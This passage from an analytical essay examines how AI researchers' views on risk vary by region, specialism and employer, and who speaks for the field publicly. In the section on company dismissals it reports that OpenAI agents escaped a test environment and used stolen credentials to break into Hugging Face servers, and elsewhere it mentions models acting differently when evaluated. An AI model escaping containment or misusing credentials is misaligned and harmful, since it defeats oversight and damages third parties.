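China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, were even further apart on HLMI, with forecasts of 28 and 76 years respectively. After allowing for seniority, citations, gender and the wording of the question, Grace and colleagues found that people educated in North America still expected HLMI to take almost three times as long as people educated in Asia did, and people educated in Europe expected it to take about 1.7 times as long.

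Asian and North American graduates, however, made almost the same forecast about truck drivers, and Europeans expected AI research to be automated sooner than either group did. The pattern therefore does not reflect general Asian optimism about technology. The regional gap is largest for the most distant and abstract milestones, about which respondents had the least evidence.

People educated in Asia again gave significantly earlier dates for HLMI in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 they expected it 11 years sooner than people educated in all other regions together. The earlier gap of 44 years isn't directly comparable, because it was between Asia and North America alone. The gap probably narrowed somewhat, though, since the average forecast fell from 45 years to 24 over the same period.

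The exact dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only three points, such as the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. Analysts must fit a curve through each person's points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Grace and colleagues processed the answers from every region in the same way, so these choices probably affect the size of the gap more than its direction.

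These results also don't show what people working in Asia think. Only about a third of the Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS 2019 worked in China, and the share was probably no higher in 2016. Many of the "Asian" respondents in the first survey must have worked in the same American laboratories as the "North Americans", so the gap was not simply due to where people worked. Their education, the subjects they chose or the way they read an English questionnaire could have caused it, but Grace and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

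People educated in Asia gave a higher median probability to extremely good outcomes than other groups did. They also gave a higher median probability to extinction or disempowerment, at 10 per cent compared with 5 per cent for people educated in Europe and North America. This regional difference may be smaller than it looks, because a small change in answers can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. Across the whole survey, 47 per cent of people gave a probability of at least 10 per cent on one extinction question, where the median was 5 per cent, and 51 per cent did on another, where the median was 10 per cent.

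People educated in Asia were 84 per cent as likely as the average researcher to respond to the 2023 survey. AI Impacts notes that a fuller response from them would have shifted the overall results toward earlier dates for advanced AI and higher risk, so their lower response rate does not suggest that the survey exaggerated researchers' concern.

The UCL survey provides little evidence about regional differences. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere on any major issue, but they give no regional figures for existential risk. About 300 respondents, or 8 per cent, were in China, which is enough for a rough comparison. However, all of them had published in English and were willing to answer in English, so they are hardly a cross-section of Chinese AI research.

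### Safety researchers and staff of frontier companies

Researchers' beliefs about advanced AI seem to depend more on their specialism than on their employer. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Academics | Company staff | Safety researchers |
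|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

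The averages are consistent with a sample of 55 academics, 14 company staff and seven safety researchers, which suggests that many of the 111 respondents skipped these questions. With groups this small, the differences between academics and company staff could easily be due to chance. The differences also do not all point the same way, since company staff were more inclined to call the risks overstated but less inclined to think AGI too distant to matter.

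The gap between safety researchers and the others over whether the risks are overstated is too large to attribute to chance, even in such a small sample. But it is weak evidence of how working on safety affects people's views, because most of the safety researchers had taken part in a fellowship for people who want to reduce the risks of AI and were presumably worried before they started.

Field suggests that many sceptics of AI risk do not know the arguments for it. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like power and self-preservation. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who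 find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

Even among these respondents, concern and scepticism overlapped. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the best available comparison of views at frontier companies and universities. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, and nine were at universities. The rest worked for other companies or nonprofits.

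The interviews were about AI that does AI research. If such systems could design better successors, which then designed still better ones, progress might become extremely fast, a scenario known as an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. Only two interviewees, a postdoctoral fellow and a doctoral student, both at universities, disliked the term "intelligence explosion".

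These proportions do not describe AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through searches for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", the programmes of related workshops, personal contacts, or a training programme for safety researchers. People who consider such subjects silly would seldom appear on such a list. But the academics were selected in much the same way and were still more sceptical than the frontier company staff, so the gap between the two groups in general may be at least as wide.

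Frontier company researchers may expect faster progress because they see unreleased models and know what their employers plan to build. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep AI that can do research for their own use, and only a fifth expected them to release it. If companies do keep it, researchers inside and outside them will see increasingly different evidence. It is unclear from the interviews how much of the gap comes from this inside knowledge and how much from the kind of person who joins a frontier company.

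Field and colleagues counted only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier companies. The frontier group therefore includes nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, and the interviews cannot show whether researchers at Chinese companies share their American counterparts' expectations.

### How a shift towards companies would change the results

As more researchers work for companies, survey results could change even if nobody changes their mind. The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the share of respondents who work for companies, *c* the percentage of them who hold a certain view, and *u* the percentage of everyone else who holds it. The overall percentage is

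*H* = *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

If *s* changes while *c* and *u* stay the same, the overall percentage changes by

Δ*H* = Δ*s* × (*c* − *u*)

If a group's share of a survey sample changes, the overall result shifts by the change in share times the gap between that group and the rest. In the UCL survey, 7 per cent of company researchers and 4 per cent of the others named hype as their greatest worry. Raising the company share from 23 to 50 per cent would add 0.27 × 3, or about 0.8 points, taking the total from roughly 4.7 to 5.5 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the 23 per cent includes government staff.

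O’Donovan and colleagues do not report existential risk by employer, but the same formula limits how much the share of researchers who name it as their greatest worry could change. If everyone who named it worked for a company or the government, 14.8 per cent of that group named it, and doubling the group to half of the sample would raise the overall figure from 3.4 to 7.4 per cent. If nobody in the group named it, the same doubling would lower the overall figure to 2.2 per cent. Even a very large shift in employment could not by itself make existential risk most researchers’ greatest worry.

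The calculation assumes that newcomers to companies hold the same views as the people already there. If a thousand academics join companies and keep their opinions, the average for the whole field stays the same, and only the averages for the two sectors change. The formula suits a field that grows through recruits who adopt their workplace's views, or one in which companies hire people who already share those views.

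The median of a combined group always lies between the medians of its parts. Company and university researchers both gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, so any mixture of the two would have the same median. The shortage of company researchers in the 2023 survey therefore did not distort that result, as long as those who responded think like those who did not.

A change in where researchers come from could have more effect. The median for people educated in Asia was 10 per cent, so as their share of conference authors grows, the overall median could rise from 5 towards 10 per cent without anyone becoming more worried. The forecast dates for HLMI would also become earlier. The forecast chance of HLMI by any given year is an average of individual probabilities, so the formula applies to it. For example, if people educated in Asia put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 50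 per cent and everyone else put it at 35 per cent, increasing the Asian-educated share of respondents from 39 per cent, as in 2023, to 59 per cent would raise the overall forecast by 3 percentage points.

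## Who speaks for AI researchers in public and to governments

Politicians and the public seldom see surveys of AI researchers and mostly hear from a small group of famous scientists, company heads and government advisers. Many of these speakers are more alarmed about advanced AI than the average researcher, and few work in Asia.

### Typical, appointed or heard

Someone can speak for a field because their views are close to those of most of its members. Members can also choose someone to speak for them, as workers choose a union leader, and that person's own views may be unusual. Other people speak for a field only in the sense that journalists and ministers listen to them, usually because of a prize, a discovery or a powerful job.

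Geoffrey Hinton is heard because he is famous for his work on neural networks, which won him a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize. No body of researchers appointed him, and as an emeritus professor in his late seventies at the University of Toronto, he is an unusual member of the field. His views may be less unusual. He has signed a statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and 47 per cent of the researchers who answered a survey question on the subject in 2023 put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similar at 10 per cent or more. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared Hinton's Turing Award, disagree about the risk. Bengio is as worried as Hinton, while LeCun has dismissed such fears for years.

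A board of directors appoints the chief executive of a frontier company, who has authority to speak only for that company. Some chief executives have been researchers. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "AI Scientists", but puts Sam Altman of OpenAI under "Other Notable Figures". None of the three is typical of a field in which most authors work at universities. Ministers still have a good reason to listen to these executives, who know what their companies' unreleased models can do and decide when to release them.

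Learned societies have the best claim to be researchers' chosen representatives. Members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elect its president and council. However, many researchers never join, and members are mainly choosing people to run conferences and journals. In April 2023, 19 current and former AAAI leaders published a letter about the risks of AI. They had more standing to speak for colleagues than Hinton or Altman, but voting for a president does not mean endorsing the president's opinion about extinction.

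### Three public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 50,000 people soon signed it. Hundreds of them, or less than 2 per cent, were leading researchers and industry figures.

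A signature does not show which parts of a letter someone agrees with. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, interviewed early signatories of the pause letter about their motives and had each one approve the account of their views. Many had signed for reasons other than a fear of extinction. Counting every signatory as someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity therefore overstates how many hold that view.

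The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, was less open to interpretation. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The organisers checked signatories' identities by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Their website labels 310 signatories "AI Scientists" and lists a position for nearly all of them. The table sorts these 310 by stated employer. I counted them by hand, so a few could belong in a different row.

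| Stated employer | AI scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 72 | 23% |
| OpenAI | 21 | 7% |
| Anthropic | 12 | 4% |
| Other companies | 25 | 8% |
| Universities and public research institutes | 161 | 52% |
| A company and a university | 8 | 3% |
| Nonprofits and others | 11 | 4% |

About half of the scientists worked only for universities or public institutes, so the statement was not mainly a company initiative. But a third of them worked for just three frontier companies, a much larger proportion than those companies' share of the field's papers. All companies together produced only 11.5 per cent of AI publications in 2024.

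The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, which probably made it easier for their employees to do the same. Meta also had a large research laboratory, but its chief AI scientist was LeCun, and only two of the 310 gave Meta as their employer. One of the two was a director of marketing science. The gap between Google's 72 signatures and Meta's two may partly reflect whom each company hired. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the signatures of 72 colleagues as independent judgements.

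The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, goes much further by calling for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement but not this one. Companies could agree that preventing extinction is a priority without changing their plans, but a ban would stop several of them from pursuing their stated goal.

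The scientists who signed include Hinton, Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and eight Nobel laureates, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company executives include Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, and Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese company Zhipu. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists two allies of President Trump, Steve Bannon and the radio host Glenn Beck. A list this broad is good evidence of a political coalition, but it doesn't reliably show what AI researchers think.

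The total number of signatures is even less informative about researchers. The institute announced almost 65,000 soon after the launch. The statement's page has since shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another of the institute's pages gives 134,015. These totals probably come from different dates. Most signatories must be members of the public, since even the largest survey of AI researchers found only about 100,000 people to invite.

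### Official panels and hearings

Governments also choose scientists to advise them. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, and an advisory panel comments on drafts. The United Nations (UN), the OECD, the European Union and the 30 countries invited to Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 nominate the panel's members. Brazil nominated a computer science professor, and Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer. The panel members represent governments and are separate from the researchers who write the report. There seems to be no published breakdown of the writers by employer or region, so it is hard to compare them with AI researchers as a whole.

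The UN has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which will report every year. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest over the expert Russia nominated.

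By the countries listed on the UN's *Panel Members* page, 12 members come from Asia (including the Middle East and Turkey), 12 from Europe, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from the United States and Canada, and one from Australia. Seven hold posts at companies, according to the page's biographies, including one at Google DeepMind and one at Meta. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

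At least seven panel members work in the United States, although the UN lists only two as American. The others include a Senegalese and a Latvian professor at Princeton and an Iranian professor at Carnegie Mellon. Four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. American research therefore has more influence on the panel than the list of countries suggests.

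Even so, the panel's membership does not match where AI researchers work, and was not meant to. China, the United States and Germany have two members each, although about 41 per cent of NeurIPS authors worked in China in 2025. The selection reflected geographical representation and gender balance, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Allotting seats by share of conference papers would fill the panel mostly with Chinese and American scientists, and the many countries that use AI but do little research on it would have little reason to trust it.

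Legislatures hear from fewer people at a time. A US Senate subcommittee held two well-known hearings on AI in 2023. Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, testified in May. Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified in July. Three of the witnesses worked for companies, three were professors, and all six worked in North America. Four also signed the extinction statement.

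Two hearings are too few to show whom legislatures usually call, but they illustrate how committees choose witnesses. Senators invite chief executives because they want to question the people whose companies they may regulate, and famous professors because they want witnesses whom reporters will quote. They have little reason to invite a researcher from Seoul to discuss an American law. A witness list that suits a committee can therefore be a poor sample of the field, even if nobody intended to favour one side.

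### Polls of risk specialists

Some surveys of "AI experts" cover people who specialise in the technology's risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 such people between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous responses and reasons. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

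Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. A university professor with 50 NeurIPS papers, none of them about risk, would not have qualified. The team invited 826 people, drawn from its own database and from colleagues whom participants suggested, and 163 of them took part. The other participants apparently came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form.

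Of the participants who gave a region, 43 per cent were in North America, 36 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in Asia. Of those who gave an employer, 45 per cent worked at universities, 24 per cent at other research organisations and 4 per cent, or nine people, at frontier companies. Sixty-one participants gave no region, so Asia's share of all participants could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if none of the 61 were in Asia, to 29 per cent, if all of them were.

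The participants estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they are. The average estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the risks. It was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and about 17 per cent for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones.

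These figures are not comparable with researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction, because a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths counted as a catastrophe. A severe cyberattack could plausibly cost that much without threatening humanity's survival. Participants also rated only risks in which they claimed expertise. Only 34 rated environmental harm, and they were probably more concerned about it than the other participants.

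Saeri and colleagues also asked who should deal with the risks, and participants gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Only nine panel members came from frontier companies, so this was mainly a judgement by outsiders about those companies' responsibilities. It may well be right, but it does not show that the companies' own researchers accept it.

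A smaller poll had much more alarming results. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. Nine people said 70 per cent or more. Nobody said less than 5 per cent, the median answer AI researchers gave to similar questions in 2023.

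The two sets of answers differ partly because the questions were different. Researchers in 2023 estimated the probability that AI would cause such an outcome, while summit attendees estimated its probability from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Some attendees also thought that humans could lose power permanently without the future going badly, so a high estimate was not always a prediction of disaster.

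The numbers are high mainly because hardly anyone attends a summit on existential security without already believing that the danger is serious. One critic said that the organisers chose guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, then circulated essays promoting some of those ideas before the poll. An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for such views, but doubted that the essays had much effect, because many guests had probably answered before reading them. The poll is a fair guide to opinion in one influential network, but not among AI researchers in general, or even among all safety researchers.

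### The shortage of speakers from Asia

Nearly all these groups have few Asian researchers. The table compares three of the groups with the field as a whole. "Asia" excludes the Middle East. The UN figures are based on members' listed countries, and the others on where people work.

| Group | Works for a company | Asia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists who signed the extinction statement, 2023 | 45% | 8% | 2% |
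| Delphi study, 2025 | 17% | 8% | no figure |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025 | no figure | at least 41% | 41% |
| AI publications with a known sector or country, 2024 | 11.5% | about half | about 29% |

Of the 310 scientists who signed the extinction statement, only six gave an employer in mainland China, while seven worked in Japan. Two worked in India, which publishes more AI papers than the United States. China already had more than a quarter of NeurIPS authors in 2022, so the later growth of Chinese research does not explain why so few scientists there signed.

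The organisers are a likelier explanation. American nonprofits ran both the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement, and they probably started with people they knew. The Delphi study came from teams in the United States and Australia. Chinese scientists may also see more risk than benefit in signing a foreign petition about government policy. They can advise the state at home through academies, universities and government laboratories, but little of that advice reaches an English-speaking audience.

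In the 2023 survey, researchers educated in Asia gave a higher median probability of human extinction or disempowerment than those educated in Europe or North America, so more speakers from Asia would not necessarily make the public debate calmer. However, many of the researchers educated in Asia probably worked in the West.

Chinese and Western scientists appear together most regularly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), first held in Oxford in 2023. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, participants at later meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai recommended red lines for AI development, described AI safety as a global public good and warned about AI systems that deceive people. Hinton took part in the Shanghai meeting in July 2025.

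The Oxford statement made the unusually specific demand that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and that governments fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* lists Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University among the signatories. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that all three also signed the declaration from the latest dialogue, in London, on large-scale harm from AI-enabled attacks.

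These statements are good evidence that some of China's most senior computer scientists take advanced AI risk seriously. Yao and his Tsinghua colleague Ya-Qin Zhang hold posts at a leading state university and have signed repeatedly, which they would be unlikely to do if the government strongly objected. But the same two names appear on both the London declaration and the superintelligence statement, and neither is typical of Chinese researchers. Yao taught at Princeton and other American universities before moving to Tsinghua, and Zhang worked for Microsoft before becoming president of the Chinese company Baidu. Most younger Chinese researchers have trained and worked only in China, and it is not known how many of them agree with Yao and Zhang.

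### Do prominent voices misrepresent the field?

Critics say that the best-known speakers give the public a false idea of what AI researchers worry about, and there is evidence for this. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked thousands of researchers to name their greatest worry, only about 3 per cent named existential risk, yet it is the subject of the extinction statement and a main theme of the other two. The same few people also speak in many places, so someone who follows the news could easily mistake one scientist's repeated appearances for agreement among several. Bengio, for example, signed the extinction and superintelligence statements, testified to the Senate, chairs one international report and co-chairs the UN panel.

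The criticism is strongest when speakers or headline writers claim to report what "AI researchers" think, and weaker when scientists speak for themselves. The extinction statement does not say that most researchers agree with it, and a warning from a minority can be correct.

Defenders of the prominent voices reply that it is better to ask specialists than a random sample of researchers, just as a city would ask structural engineers whether a bridge is safe rather than a cross-section of people with physics degrees. Most AI researchers work on problems such as making image classifiers more accurate, and few have studied how a very capable system might escape human control. On this view, 50 people who have spent years on that question should count for more than 5,000 who have thought about it only while answering a survey.

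This is a strong reply, but it applies to fewer speakers than its supporters sometimes assume. Hinton spent his career working out how neural networks learn, so he is an expert on the technology but not a specialist in its risks. Altman is not a researcher, and the entertainers and politicians who signed the open letters know less about the subject than an ordinary NeurIPS author. The argument applies much better to people who do technical work on safety, most of whom are not famous.

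Many AI risk specialists chose their field because AI already worried them, whereas few structural engineers chose theirs because they expected bridges to collapse. If 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers think a catastrophe likely, and 20 per cent of them become risk specialists compared with 1 per cent of the other 900, there will be 20 worried specialists and nine unworried ones. About 69 per cent of specialists will then think a catastrophe likely, compared with 10 per cent of the whole field, even if none of them has learned anything from the work.

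Because worried researchers are more likely to enter the specialism, agreement among specialists is weaker evidence than it would be in engineering. The specialists may still be right, since those researchers may have had good reasons to worry. Following people from before they enter the specialism would help to separate the effect of this selection from the effect of studying the arguments. If sceptics who were paid to study the arguments for several years usually became more worried, that would be evidence in the specialists' favour.

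Engineers can also learn from collapsed bridges, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of the kind in question. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants have no proven record as forecasters. They cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. But superforecasters earned that record mostly on questions settled within a year or two, so it is not a reliable guide to their accuracy about 2100 either.

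Specialists therefore deserve extra weight mainly for their explanations of how a disaster could happen, because other researchers can test these. For instance, they can check whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being evaluated. Specialists' estimates of how likely a disaster is deserve less deference, because no group has yet shown that it can make them well.

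## Does working for an AI company bias what researchers say about risk?

Working for an AI company restricts what researchers can say about its systems, but the evidence does not show that it makes them consistently exaggerate or understate the danger. Many critics of the industry think it does, and conclude that governments should listen to university researchers instead. Their argument needs four premises:

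1. The best evidence about the most advanced AI is inside companies.
2. Company employees have financial and legal reasons to watch what they say.
3. Those reasons push their statements in a consistent direction.
4. University researchers are freer to speak, and know enough to correct the picture.

There is good evidence that companies keep important facts secret and that employees have reasons to be careful. The evidence that this biases what employees say about risk in one direction is much weaker. Secrecy also weakens the case for trusting university researchers more, because they can know less when companies hold more of the best evidence.

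### Evidence that only companies have

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a frontier company. Anthropic gave METR an unusually close look inside the company through data on how it trains models, test scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded, with much less confidence, that most of the speed-up came from AI doing research.

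A professor who had tested every model on the market, but had no access to unreleased ones, could easily have reasoned well and still been wrong about whether AI progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone leave room to argue that it has not, apart from one jump. The scores of the unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

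METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it lists the important evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment of how strong that evidence is.

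On 27 November the chair of the British House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on the company. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that commercial sensitivity justifies withholding the material from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

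For an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had far less access, working only from the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. After the company read a draft, Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes and kept all their conclusions. Two reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that only the later one had redactions. It drew on details of how Anthropic trains its models, which are more useful to competitors.

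Plenty of evidence about AI risk is available outside AI companies. Economists can study AI's effects on jobs, police forces can study its use in fraud, and university researchers can study the inner workings of models that anyone can download. Companies have the best evidence mainly about their newest systems and the speed of progress, but these subjects matter most for judging the risk from advanced AI.

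### The certainty trough

People with the best evidence are not necessarily the most confident. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explained why in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew the assumptions behind them and had many doubts. Officials who supported the missile programmes and used the figures were much more certain. People further away, such as supporters of rival weapons, were also very doubtful.

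MacKenzie drew this as a curve, with distance from the research along the bottom and uncertainty up the side. The curve starts high, dips in the middle and rises again. He called the dip the "certainty trough". The name is slightly confusing because people in the trough are the most certain.

Caveats can disappear even between two versions of one document. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. The public version left out that possibility and presented two as a firm upper limit. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's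 main indicators.

METR's own "twice as fast" result is also less certain than it sounds. Mowshowitz gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. MacKenzie's theory predicts this kind of uncertainty among people close to the work.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite the same idea as a reason to distrust people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. It only partly supports their argument. MacKenzie's confident officials were committed to the missile programmes, but the doubtful engineers also depended on those programmes for their salaries. The engineers differed from the officials in having produced the figures themselves.

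The theory that closeness breeds doubt fits AI forecasts less well. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path towards AI that automates AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Under the theory, the company researchers should have been less certain. This may be because they know today's models first-hand but, like everyone else, have to extrapolate to predict future ones. A fair test would be to ask engineers, managers and executives at one company the same questions and compare how wide a range each group gave.

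### Shares, contracts and dismissals

AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, which gives them a personal interest in the company's reputation. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, risked losing shares they had already earned.

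Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, though he said the shares he stood to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

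A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Because the agreement was secret, the public could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to make any. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence that they were satisfied with its safety work.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks don't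 involve breaking the law. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In 2025, California passed SB 53, a law that protects some staff at frontier AI companies who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such cases. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. The firings came after OpenAI disclosed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the incident.

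One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three, including Jasmine Wang, for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had shared.

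Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break company policy for the sake of safety by sharing a detail he thinks an investigator needs. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages, which are confidential. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI has talked about the dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That could happen whatever OpenAI's motives were, because staff who deal with outside evaluators now know that a mistake could get them fired.

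Company researchers still speak publicly about risk. Many signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and an Anthropic employee resigned over safety in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that his company's leaders bring up the risks themselves and encourage staff to think about them. Contracts and confidentiality rules mostly restrict specific information. An engineer can tell a newspaper that AI might wipe out humanity without breaking any agreement, but would break one by revealing that last week's safety test failed. The public can therefore hear strong opinions from company researchers without getting the facts needed to check them.

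### Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton had worked part-time at Google for ten years when he resigned in spring 2023, aged 75. The New York Times reported that he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The same day, Hinton objected that the article implied he wanted to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". In later interviews he said that he had also wanted to retire, that he was finding technical work harder, and that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety.

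By his own account, Hinton watched his words even though nobody had threatened him. He was already rich, having sold a company to Google for $44 million in 2013. If someone in that position felt he had to consider his employer's interests, a young researcher who is still earning her shares probably feels that pressure more strongly.

Hinton's caution led him to say less about danger, which fits the claim that companies play it down. But he became alarmed only shortly before he resigned from Google, so the company had not kept his fears quiet for years. He had previously thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

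Hinton's case does not fit a simple division between free academics and constrained employees. He was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto while he worked for Google, but he still did not feel free to speak. He gained that freedom when he left Google, but he also lost access to its unreleased systems. His public influence has grown since 2023, though he presumably has less first-hand knowledge of the newest models.

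### Do companies play the danger down or up?

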